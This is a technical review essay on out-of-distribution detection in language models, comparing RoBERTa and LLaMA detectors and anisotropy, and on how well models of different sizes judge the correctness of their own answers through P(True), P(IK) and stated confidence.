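For far-OOD detection, Liu and colleagues used either newsgroup posts sorted by topic (20 Newsgroups) or single sentences from film reviews (SST-2) as the familiar texts. The unfamiliar texts came from six or seven other datasets, including questions, sentence pairs for testing inference, and the English side of translation data. For near-OOD detection, they used CLINC150, a collection of requests to a digital assistant. They treated half of the banking request types as familiar and the other half as new, then did the same with travel requests.

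They tested each LLaMA model as released, and then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version. For LLaMA, they used the vector of the last token. RoBERTa uses a marker at the start of the text, but LLaMA reads from left to right, so its first vector contains nothing about the rest of the sentence.

Two of the four detectors rely on the scores that the model gives to the possible labels. One is the maximum softmax probability. The other, the energy score, combines the raw label scores f without turning them into probabilities:

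energy score = log Σ exp(f_i)

Suppose one text gets scores of 5 and 1 for two labels, and another gets 2 and −2. Softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, so both texts have a top probability of 0.98. Their energy scores are 5.02 and 2.02, so the second text looks much less familiar.

The remaining two detectors use the text's vector, z. Mahalanobis distance starts from the average vector μ_c of each familiar class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the familiar vectors spread in each direction. In its usual form, the distance is

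min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

If familiar vectors have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a text 10 units from the average gets a score of 1 in the first direction and 100 in the second.

Cosine distance ignores both length and spread. It finds the familiar example z_i whose direction is closest to that of the new text:

1 − max over i of (z · z_i) / (|z| |z_i|)

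Cosine distance can work with one familiar example per class, whereas Mahalanobis distance needs enough of them to estimate Σ.

### Far-OOD detection is too easy to separate the models

On 20 Newsgroups, without fine-tuning, RoBERTa had an AUROC of 0.998 with Mahalanobis distance and LLaMA-7B had 0.997. With cosine distance, both had 0.998. The three larger LLaMA models scored between 0.993 and 1. The tie mostly shows that the task is easy, because a score of 0.998 leaves almost no room for improvement. It doesn't establish that RoBERTa is a good stand-in for LLaMA in general.

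On the film-review sentences, where there was a little more room for improvement, cosine distance scored 0.919 with RoBERTa and 0.990 with LLaMA-7B. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar sentences, it also accepted 41% of unfamiliar ones with RoBERTa and less than 1% with LLaMA-7B. Mahalanobis distance did better with RoBERTa, scoring 0.971, but still accepted 15% of unfamiliar sentences.

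The label-based detectors did badly on LLaMA without fine-tuning. On 20 Newsgroups, the maximum softmax probability scored between 0.441 and 0.622 across the four model sizes. On film reviews, its score fell from 0.939 at 13 billion parameters to 0.776 at 65 billion. This was probably because the models had not been trained to reply with a label, so the probability of the first token of "positive" or "negative" meant very little. The drop is therefore weak evidence that larger models are worse at estimating their own uncertainty. After fine-tuning, LLaMA-7B scored 0.959 and 0.947 on the two tasks.

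### Banking requests

The near-OOD results differ far more between models. These are the AUROCs on the banking requests:

| Detector | RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned | LLaMA-7B, as released | LLaMA-65B, as released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.821 | 0.958 | 0.896 | 0.951 |
| Cosine distance | 0.793 | 0.964 | 0.891 | 0.956 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.670 | 0.936 | 0.720 | 0.823 |
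| Energy score | 0.717 | 0.930 | 0.722 | 0.826 |

Even without fine-tuning, LLaMA-7B beat the fine-tuned RoBERTa with every detector. Anyone who used RoBERTa's scores to judge whether near-OOD detection is feasible on modern models would have been much too pessimistic.

Liu and colleagues also examined individual errors. In one test, questions about a bank balance were the familiar class and questions about bills were the new one. RoBERTa misclassified most requests like "what are my bills this month" as questions about the bank balance. LLaMA usually distinguished the two classes but failed on "what is the balance on my bills", which shares nearly all its vocabulary with the familiar class.

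Fine-tuning mattered about as much as size. It raised LLaMA-7B's cosine score from 0.891 to 0.964, slightly above that of the untuned model with nine times as many parameters. It also harmed LLaMA-7B's far-OOD detection much less than Uppaal's group had seen in RoBERTa. On 20 Newsgroups, RoBERTa's cosine score fell from 0.998 to 0.978, while LLaMA-7B's fell from 0.998 to 0.993.

Of the four detectors, Mahalanobis distance performs best on RoBERTa, while cosine distance performs best on the fine-tuned LLaMA. The relative ranking of the energy score and the maximum softmax probability also reverses between the two models. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Podolskiy and others that favoured Mahalanobis distance for BERT on this kind of request.

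This is only a small problem for the older research. An engineer who chose Mahalanobis distance because of the RoBERTa result would have lost 0.006 AUROC on LLaMA, but gained 0.002 on the travel requests. Liu and colleagues averaged over five runs but did not report how much the runs varied, so differences this small may be noise. The broader advice to prefer distances to label scores holds for both models, although the benefit is much smaller on the fine-tuned LLaMA.

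The amount of familiar data affects the ranking of detection methods more than the choice of model does. With one example per class, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.5 on every task, because one example gives no information about spread. Cosine distance reached 0.905 on banking and 0.991 on 20 Newsgroups. With five examples per class on banking, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.863 and cosine distance scored 0.962. These results are a good reason to prefer cosine distance when examples are scarce, and that reason is unrelated to LLaMA's size.

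### Predicting the 65-billion-parameter result

The four LLaMA sizes make it possible to check whether smaller models would have predicted the largest. Without fine-tuning, cosine distance on the banking requests gives 0.891, 0.903 and 0.910 at 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. These points lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of size. The best-fitting line is

AUROC ≈ 0.868 + 0.029 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

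At 65 billion it predicts about 0.92. The measured value was 0.956.

An error of 0.035 is large when AUROC is this close to its maximum of 1. The line predicts a score 0.079 below the maximum, but the model was only 0.044 below it, a little over half as much. If the trend in the three smaller models had continued, a model would have needed about a trillion parameters to reach 0.956. The shape of the curve doesn't explain the error, since fitting the logarithm of the shortfall instead gives a prediction of 0.919. The same procedure also underpredicts performance on the travel requests, giving 0.954 against a measured 0.976.

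A forecaster would have gone further wrong with Mahalanobis distance. Its banking scores at the three smaller sizes were 0.896, 0.905 and 0.895, which suggests that size makes no difference, but the score at 65 billion parameters was 0.951. On travel requests, the scores rose to 0.942, fell to 0.926 and then rose to 0.959.

Liu and colleagues describe the improvement at 65 billion parameters as a dramatic surge. That may be right, but there is only one model at each size, and the 65-billion-parameter model might just happen to be good at this task. The agreement between banking and travel doesn't rule that out, because both results come from the same model. Testing several separately trained models at each size would settle the question, but few researchers could afford to train them. Either way, the results from the three smaller models fell on a neat line across a fourfold range of sizes,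 and extending that line failed to predict the result for a model twice as large.

### Anisotropy as an explanation

Liu and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why cosine distance works well on LLaMA. They measured anisotropy as the average cosine between pairs of different sentences. On the banking requests, it was 0.999 for RoBERTa and 0.553 for LLaMA-7B, which means two typical requests are about 2 degrees apart in RoBERTa and 56 degrees apart in LLaMA.

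A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or 0.98, so by this measure they are nearly identical, even though they share only the 10. Subtracting that shared component leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1. In a language model, the shared component might be something that every sentence's vector contains regardless of the sentence's meaning.

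The explanation runs into trouble with RoBERTa's own results. RoBERTa had a cosine score of 0.998 on 20 Newsgroups, the same as LLaMA-7B. If crowded vectors ruined cosine distance, that score should have been impossible. (Liu and colleagues measured anisotropy only on the CLINC150 requests, but it would be surprising if RoBERTa's vectors were well spread on newsgroup posts.)

The reason is that AUROC depends only on order. A detector works perfectly if every familiar text has a cosine of 0.9999 with its nearest example and every unfamiliar one has 0.9990. In fact, a large shared component does surprisingly little harm if it is the same size in every vector. Call its length c, and let a and b be the parts of two vectors that differ. When a and b are short compared with c,

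1 − cosine ≈ |a − b|² / 2c²

For the vectors above, this gives 4/200, or 0.02, as expected. So cosine distance ranks texts by the ordinary distance between their distinctive parts, which is a sensible way to detect novelty.

The shared component causes problems for cosine distance when its size varies from text to text. The vectors (10, 1) and (5, 1) have the same distinctive part, the second coordinate, but their cosine is 0.995. That is about the same as for (10, 1) and (10, 0), where one vector has no distinctive part. Irrelevant variation in the shared component can therefore hide meaningful differences in the distinctive part. The average cosine doesn't show whether the shared component varies in this way, so an average of 0.999 alone cannot predict whether cosine distance will fail.

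Mahalanobis distance subtracts the class average from each vector, which removes any constant shared component. If that component were RoBERTa's main problem on banking requests, switching to Mahalanobis distance should have closed most of the gap to LLaMA, but it only reduced the gap from 0.171 to 0.137. The gap was 0.266 with the maximum softmax probability, which doesn't compare directions at all. RoBERTa evidently separates these requests less well than LLaMA on all three measures, and anisotropy accounts for a fairly small part of the difference.

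The results on film reviews fit the explanation better. Before fine-tuning, Mahalanobis distance beat cosine distance by 0.052 on RoBERTa and by 0.001 on LLaMA-7B. Even these results aren't conclusive, because Mahalanobis distance also corrects for spread. The study didn't run a cleaner test, which would subtract the average vector from all of RoBERTa's vectors and then apply cosine distance again.

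### Whether modern models are isotropic

An average cosine of 0.553 is far below RoBERTa's, but also far from the zero expected of isotropic vectors, which spread evenly in all directions. Liu and colleagues' claim that large language models in general have isotropic vectors is therefore stronger than their measurements support.

Average cosine is also an imperfect measure of isotropy. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) cites an argument by Rudman and others that isotropy concerns how evenly variance is distributed across dimensions. If half of a large set of vectors lie near (10, 1) and half near (−10, 1), their average cosine is close to zero, though nearly all the variance lies along one axis. LLaMA's lower average cosine therefore shows that its vectors have less of a common direction, but not whether their variance is spread evenly across dimensions.

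The difference between encoders and decoders doesn't explain LLaMA's low anisotropy either. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) compared random words in several models and found far more anisotropy in GPT-2, a decoder, than in BERT. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) altered Llama models so that each token could use the words on both sides, as in BERT, and this change alone increased anisotropy in every layer. These findings conflict on whether reading in both directions goes with more or less anisotropy, so something else must also matter.

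Newer models vary widely in anisotropy. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) examined six large modern models and found about 60 times as much anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as in the next most anisotropic. It measured the vectors a model stores for individual tokens, before any context, so it doesn't directly contradict the LLaMA measurement. But it does make it unsafe to assume that any particular modern model is isotropic. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) gives a reason to expect anisotropy to persist, because it traces the property to self-attention, the operation through which tokens draw on one another's vectors, which BERT and today's leading models both use. In 2026, *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* still described transformer vectors as often anisotropic.

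Researchers also disagree about how much anisotropy matters. According to *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), methods that reduce it usually improve performance, while *The Shape of Learning* (2023) cites an extensive evaluation that found no statistically significant gains. An engineer can avoid much of this problem by processing the vectors first. For example, *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) computes cosine distances after whitening, which centres the vectors and evens out their spread.

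### What else differed between RoBERTa and LLaMA

LLaMA-7B has about 20 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-large. It is also a decoder rather than an encoder, and it was trained on different, more recent text.

The fine-tuning also differed. RoBERTa got a new output layer that chooses among labels. LLaMA learned to write the label as text, and training changed only small added matrices, not its original parameters. When Liu and colleagues gave LLaMA an output layer too, detection got worse, especially with the distance-based methods. Some of RoBERTa's disadvantage on banking requests may therefore come from its fine-tuning. On the far-OOD tasks, the fine-tuned RoBERTa scores come from an earlier paper, so other details of the set-up may differ too.

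LLaMA's training data may also include the test requests, since CLINC150 dates from 2019. If the labels were included too, LLaMA might separate these request types more easily than it would a bank's private categories.

These other factors can change scores even among models of almost the same size. After fine-tuning, cosine distance on the banking requests scored 0.932 with OPT-6.7B (an older decoder from Meta), 0.964 with LLaMA-7B and 0.970 with LLaMA2-7B. That range of 0.038 is twice the gain from enlarging the untuned LLaMA from 7 to 30 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues also found that storing LLaMA-7B's numbers in 8 bits instead of 32 lowered its cosine score on film reviews from 0.990 to 0.960.

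The study did not include a decoder of RoBERTa's size, such as the 345-million-parameter GPT-2, which would have helped to separate the effect of size from that of architecture. Its results are therefore much stronger evidence that LLaMA-7B is better than RoBERTa at these tasks than that larger models are better in general.

### Later comparisons

In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2025) ran ten detectors on vectors from BERT-large and several modern models. The 12 tasks included spotting spam among ordinary text messages and picking out unfamiliar topics. For LLaMA-2-7B, Xiao and Fan used versions that other researchers had adapted to produce better text vectors. The first stage taught the model to use context on both sides of a word. A further stage, contrastive training, moved the vectors of related texts closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart.

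With each text's vector taken as the average over its tokens, BERT's mean AUROC across detectors and tasks was 0.677. LLaMA-2 scored 0.627 after the first stage and 0.780 after supervised contrastive training. Although the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 has 20 times as many parameters as BERT, it did worse on nine of the 12 tasks until it was trained for the purpose, after which it did better on all 12. Its first-stage result isn't typical, since LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B beat BERT after that stage alone, averaging about 0.71.

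Xiao and Fan also found that the ranking of detectors depended on which model produced the vectors. A simple nearest-neighbour method came fifth of the ten on BERT. The same method came first, with an average of 0.907, when they took each detector's best result over all the models. That comparison overstates how well every method would perform in practice, since a real user can't choose the best model after seeing the answers.

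The study also tested prompting, which is often the only option for outsiders testing a closed system. Mistral-7B was given 100 normal texts and rated how abnormal each new text was. Its average AUROC was 0.559, compared with 0.792 for the nearest-neighbour method on vectors from the contrastively trained Mistral. Prompting did much better than the nearest-neighbour method (0.821 against 0.537) on one film-review task, where negative reviews counted as abnormal. Prompting seems to work when the difference is a concept the model can name, but it seems to work poorly when the model has to infer what 100 examples have in common.

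Probabilities from large models can also work well when they are compared with the right baseline. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) divides the probability that an original model gives a text by the probability that a fine-tuned copy gives it. A high ratio means that fine-tuning on the familiar data lowered the text's probability or barely raised it.

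With newsgroup posts as the familiar set and film-review sentences as the unfamiliar one, probability alone ranked the two sets almost perfectly backwards on Llama-2-7B, with an AUROC of 0.008, while the ratio scored 1.000. The backwards ranking is probably due to length, because a text's probability is a product with one factor per token, which makes short sentences more probable than long posts. The ratio largely cancels this effect. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier study of smaller models had found the ratio inferior to contrastive learning. They found that the ratio did better than contrastive learning as models grew, so anyone relying on the small-model ranking would have discarded the method that worked better on larger models.

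All of these methods depend on a set of familiar texts or labels, but many uses of a modern model don't come with labels. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a news summarizer that receives a recipe, and builds a detector from the vectors of individual tokens. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats each choice of the next token as a classification and applies adapted OOD methods to find false statements in reasoning tasks. This is a different task from detecting unfamiliar inputs, since a model can make a reasoning error on a completely familiar problem.

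### "Trust The Typical"

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to safety filtering in *Trust The Typical*, treating harmful prompts as out-of-distribution. Their system, T3, learns from about 40,000 prompts, all of them safe, and flags whatever looks different. They cite the isotropy finding of Liu, Zhan and colleagues as the reason that simple distances now work.

T3 converts each prompt into vectors with three small embedding models, one of which has 0.6 billion parameters, instead of using the internal vectors of the model it protects. For each embedding model, it computes four measures of how the prompt relates to its neighbours, such as whether the prompt falls within the neighbourhood of any safe prompt. A statistical model fitted to safe prompts then combines the 12 measures into one score. So a small model can be useful for screening inputs to a frontier system even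 if it is a poor guide to how that system behaves.

On OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts, the better version of T3 had an AUROC of 0.994 and flagged 2% of safe prompts at the threshold that caught 95% of the offensive ones. On BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, the same version had an AUROC of 0.608. The best figures may depend on the test set-up, because two of the four measures use the other prompts under test as well as the safe examples, and there are no other prompts when one arrives alone. Without those two measures, the false alarm rate rose to between 20% and 35% in a separate test.

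The paper's own baselines give some evidence against the claim that isotropy makes simple distances effective. Plain Mahalanobis distance on modern text vectors scored 0.726 on OffensEval but 0.272 on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, which means that harmful instructions usually looked more typical than safe prompts. Larger embedding models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, did not reliably help. As the embedding model grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, one baseline that models the safe vectors as a mixture of bell curves improved from 0.625 to 0.694 on a set of toxic comments but fell from 0.728 to 0.692 on OffensEval.

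The distinction between near-OOD and far-OOD inputs explains these results better than isotropy does. When Ganguly and colleagues used mathematics problems as the familiar set and philosophy, literature or cooking as the unfamiliar one, nearly every method did extremely well. They then tested pairs of chatbot replies, sometimes differing by a single word, in which human raters had preferred one reply to the other. The cosine similarity between the preferred and rejected replies was above 0.95, and every method, including T3, scored about 0.5.

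## Experiments that vary size when models judge their own answers

The detectors described so far score a text by its vectors or its probabilities, but a model that writes answers can also be asked whether an answer is right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested this on Anthropic models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, each pretrained on 850 billion tokens. The series therefore avoids most of the training differences that complicated the comparison of RoBERTa with LLaMA. The models had no post-training, except in one brief experiment.

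### Choosing among lettered answers

Kadavath and colleagues began with multiple-choice questions. The prompt labeled the options (A), (B) and so on, and the model's confidence in an option was the probability it gave to that letter. On BIG Bench, a large collection of tasks from many research groups, ECE fell as the models grew, and it fell further when the prompt included a few solved examples. Calibration was worse when the models had to write out the chosen answer in full instead of giving its letter.

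Replacing the last option with "none of the above" sharply reduced accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and twenty solved examples did not help. A model can evidently rank several candidate answers well without being able to tell whether any of them is right.

*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) later found a use for the same "none of the above" option. Each model wrote several answers, chose the best and also gave a probability to "none of the above", which served only as a warning sign. This raised the AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons for the largest and smallest of the paper's five models. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a model that underuses the option on every question may still give it slightly more probability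 when its answers are bad, and AUROC depends only on how those probabilities rank the questions.

Only one experiment used a post-trained version of the models, which was trained on human preferences. Its confidence was far too extreme, but dividing its scores by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed calibration on three tests. With two options, this lowers a confidence of 99% to 86%. BERT was harder to correct because related datasets needed very different temperatures, as Desai and Durrett found. Kadavath and colleagues warn that heavier reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that no temperature can fix.

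### P(True): checking a written answer

For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues had the model write an answer. They then gave the same model a new prompt containing the question, the proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A). If the question is "Who was the third president of the United States?" and the proposed answer is James Monroe, a good checker should give most of the probability to (B), because the correct answer is Thomas Jefferson.

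With a fixed prompt, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones but was poorly calibrated. Giving the model twenty solved examples from the same task improved calibration much more than AUROC. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, mainly when the answers were short.

P(True) improved with model size in almost every case. Kadavath and colleagues also compared each model's overall accuracy with its accuracy on the answers it rated more than 50% likely to be true. The gap widened with size, and they take this as a sign that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them.

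But the gap could widen even if checking didn't improve at all. For example, a checker might approve 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If a small model is right 5% of the time, 17% of its approved answers are right, a gain of 12 points. If a larger model is right 50% of the time, 80% of its approved answers are right with the same checker, a gain of 30 points.

Kadavath and colleagues provide better evidence with a cross-test, in which models of each size judged answers written by models of every size. Measured by AUROC, larger models were better judges, and smaller models' answers were easier to judge, whichever model did the judging. So when a model judges its own answers, greater size makes it a better judge but also makes the answers harder to judge.

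On one task, the Python programming problems in HumanEval, variety among a model's sampled answers became a less reliable sign of error as models grew. Its AUROC fell because the larger models wrote many different programs that all worked. Semantic entropy later addressed the same problem in ordinary prose by counting paraphrases as one answer.

### The floor effect

Kadavath and colleagues left out models below 800 million parameters because they did poorly on many of the tests. A very weak model can look surprisingly good at judging itself, as the Brier score shows:

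Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p_i − c_i)²

Here p_i is the model's P(True) for answer i, and c_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a model that always assigns 50% scores 0.25. The table compares two imaginary models that each answer 100 questions.

| Model | Right answers | P(True) | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 2 | 2% on every answer | 0.02 | 0.5 |
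| Strong | 50 | 80% on one half, where 40 are right; 20% on the other half, where 10 are right | 0.16 | 0.8 |

The weak model's Brier score is eight times better, though it can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The same problem arose in the real experiments. On HumanEval, the small models' answers were nearly all wrong, so they could get a low Brier score by giving every answer a P(True) near zero. This was also true of arithmetic and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

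One remedy is to compare the score with that of a constant guess equal to the model's accuracy. The constant guess scores 0.02 for the weak model, so the weak model's P(True) adds nothing. It scores 0.25 for the strong model, whose actual score is 36% lower. AUROC avoids the false impression of skill but becomes very unstable when a model has few right answers. If there are only two, moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUROC by 0.5.

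### P(IK): predicting success before answering

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a model's estimate from the question alone that it will answer correctly. The models could not make this estimate without extra training, so Kadavath and colleagues had each model answer every training question 30 times. If 20 answers were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then gave the model an extra output, computed from the vector at the question's last token, and fine-tuned the whole model to predict the labels. For a question with 20 right answers out of 30, the training loss is lowest when the model predicts two thirds.

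The labels measure whether a model answers correctly, rather than whether it knows the answer. For example, a model that picked whole numbers at random would be right 74% of the time when asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100.

When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) only on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it transferred unevenly to other tasks. For the table, they counted a question as known if the model answered it correctly in more than half of its attempts. All figures are for the 52-billion-parameter model.

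| Test task | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (filling in a passage's missing word) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
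| GSM8K (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained predictor did worse than a constant guess of 50%, because it gave low values to nearly everything, including passages the model could complete. On arithmetic, it ranked questions even better than on trivia but was badly calibrated. Larger models generally transferred better, with higher AUROC on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python. With broader training, the predictor went from mostly underconfident to overconfident on GSM8K.

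P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was added. This happened even though the training had used only bare questions. The result is encouraging for systems that can search the web, but incorrect hints for mathematics problems partly misled the models.

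Kadavath and colleagues also checked whether P(IK) reflects a model's own knowledge or just the difficulty of the question. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models, with the same design but different pretraining data, on trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it could answer and 0.408 on those only model B could. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only it could answer and 0.409 on those only model A could. The models show some self-knowledge, but a difference of 6 or 7 percentage points is small.

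In a second test, they trained both models to predict which questions A would get right, and both reached an AUROC of 0.863. When they trained the models to predict B's correct answers instead, B did somewhat better (0.872) than A (0.846). Apparently, another model of similar ability can learn most of what P(IK) learns.

### Newer tests of P(True)

Kapikiran and colleagues repeated the P(True) test on five models from 2025 and 2026. The table gives results for TruthfulQA, where common misconceptions lead to wrong answers, and for questions from medical entrance exams.

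| Model | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA AUROC | Medical accuracy | Medical AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 (size undisclosed) | 65.0% | 0.708 | 42.2% | 0.639 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.0% | 0.509 | 40.1% | 0.500 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.7% | 0.731 | 30.9% | 0.675 |
| Gemma 4 E4B (about 4 billion parameters) | 48.5% | 0.712 | 19.1% | 0.669 |
| Ministral 3 (3 billion) | 36.5% | 0.572 | 20.2% | 0.652 |

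Accuracy mostly rises with model size, but AUROC does not. Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that small models can judge their own answers as reliably as large ones. The 2022 cross-test suggests another reading, that larger models are better judges but make mistakes that are harder to spot. Kapikiran and colleagues did not have every model judge the same set of answers, which would decide between the two readings.

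GPT-OSS-120B scored no better than guessing, probably more because of the test than because of the model. It normally reasons before it answers, but P(True) is calculated from the first letter it gives. The average probability of the tokens in its medical answers had an AUROC of 0.739, so its outputs did contain usable information about which answers were right.

Training also affects the result when size is similar. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) measured P(True) on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Within the Qwen2.5 family, AUROC rose from 0.765 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.886 at 7 billion. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of a reasoning model scored only 0.463.

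Even the 0.886 is less impressive than it looks. Phalod chose each answer by its average log probability per token, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen was right 60% of the time under that rule. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked a compressed version of the same model for the letter of its answer, and it was right 88% of the time. Many of the mistakes in Phalod's test were therefore answers the model would not have chosen if asked directly, which made them unusually easy for it to reject.

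Other recent studies disagree about whether self-assessment improves with size. In *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), the AUROC for self-knowledge was near chance at 1.5 billion parameters, reached 0.78 at 7 billion and then stayed between 0.73 and 0.83 up to 72 billion. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) measured how much more often models withdrew wrong answers than right ones. This difference grew from 17 to 28 points across three sizes of GPT-5.4, stayed flat in Gemma and shrank from 30 to 11 points in Qwen, although the largest Qwen was a specialized coding model. A survey, *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), still reports that larger models generally assess themselves better, with exceptions among reasoning models. Self-assessment improved with size in Anthropic's 2022 series, but it doesn't do so consistently across model families.

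### Confidence stated in words

Even users who can't see a model's probabilities can ask it to state its confidence. Shen tested this on 11 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model gave a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. These are the results for Qwen2.5, before any correction:

| Parameters | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
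| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |

ECE on ARC fell from 0.497 to 0.023 because the models' accuracy rose towards their stated confidence, which hardly changed. The median stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests, so the fall in ECE does not show a large gain in self-awareness.

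A program that said "90%" after every answer would show the same improvement. Its ECE would be 0.5 at 40% accuracy, 0.2 at 70% and 0.02 at 88%. At 98% accuracy, the ECE would rise to 0.08 because the program would be underconfident.

In the table, the 1.5-billion-parameter model on ARC and the 7-billion-parameter model on TruthfulQA have similar accuracy (66.5% and 69.2%) and almost identical ECEs (0.210 and 0.211). The larger model was as overconfident on harder questions as the smaller model was on easier ones. A lower ECE on a fixed test is therefore poor evidence that larger models express uncertainty better, and it gives little reason to trust a frontier system's stated confidence on problems at the edge of its ability.

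This explanation may not apply to the lettered probabilities in the 2022 study. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG Bench tasks, whereas a fixed level of confidence would have produced a strong one.

AUROC is the better test of whether stated confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. In Qwen, it rose to 0.655 on ARC, a modest but real improvement. Elsewhere it rose less consistently. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma answered 89% of ARC questions correctly but had an AUROC of 0.509, so its stated confidence was nearly useless for identifying the 11% it got wrong.

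Temperature scaling couldn't calibrate the weakest models either. It divides the log-odds of the stated confidence by a constant, so any value above 50% stays above 50%. The smallest Qwen answered 22.4% of TruthfulQA questions correctly but almost always stated a confidence above 50%, so its ECE is at least 0.276 at any temperature. Shen measured 0.283. Adding a constant to the log-odds removes this limit and lowered the ECE to 0.060, but it doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence. Shen also used 200 labelled questions per test to look for a confidence threshold above which the error rate would reliably stay below 20%, and found one for only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and test.

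Shen's largest model has 14 billion parameters, and there are signs that results change above that size. In *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025), models with 7 and 13 billion parameters stated about 99% confidence on average, while the 70-billion-parameter model was not severely overconfident. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) found that the AUROC of stated confidence generally improved with size in reasoning models from 4 to 120 billion parameters. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested whether confidence stays stable when the wording changes and found only a mild and inconsistent improvement with size.

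### Uncertainty over a long text

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied whether a model's uncertainty while writing matches how well it predicts human text. A model is entropy calibrated if

average entropy of its own text = average log loss on human text

Suppose the log loss is 3 bits per token and the entropy is 4 bits. The model then writes as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens at each step, although its uncertainty about human text is equivalent to choosing among 8. Too much entropy makes text incoherent, and too little makes it repetitive. In models without post-training, entropy starts close to the log loss and rises as the text gets longer.

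Cao and colleagues offer a simplified explanation for this. They assume that the probability of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, a power law. A model counts the tokens in its training text and generates text by sampling from those counts. If it draws a token that it saw only once, it has too few examples of what comes next, and everything that follows is much more random. When such tokens make up 1% of the training text, the chance of having drawn at least one is about 10% after 10 tokens and 63% after 100.

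With enough data, the probability of drawing one of these rare tokens is proportional to

m^(1/α − 1)

For α = 1.5, the exponent is −1/3, so ten times as much data cuts the probability by slightly more than half. For α close to 1, the exponent is close to zero, and more data hardly lowers the probability because it keeps introducing new rare tokens.

To test this, Cao and colleagues measured four families of models with about 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They found that α was close to 1 for Wikipedia articles and stories, and 1.5 for solutions to programming problems. Calibration error scaled with model size to the power of about −0.05 for the two kinds of prose and −0.3 for code. Going from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters would therefore cut the error by 17% on prose and 68% on code. With an exponent of −0.10, cutting the error tenfold would take 10 billion times as much data.

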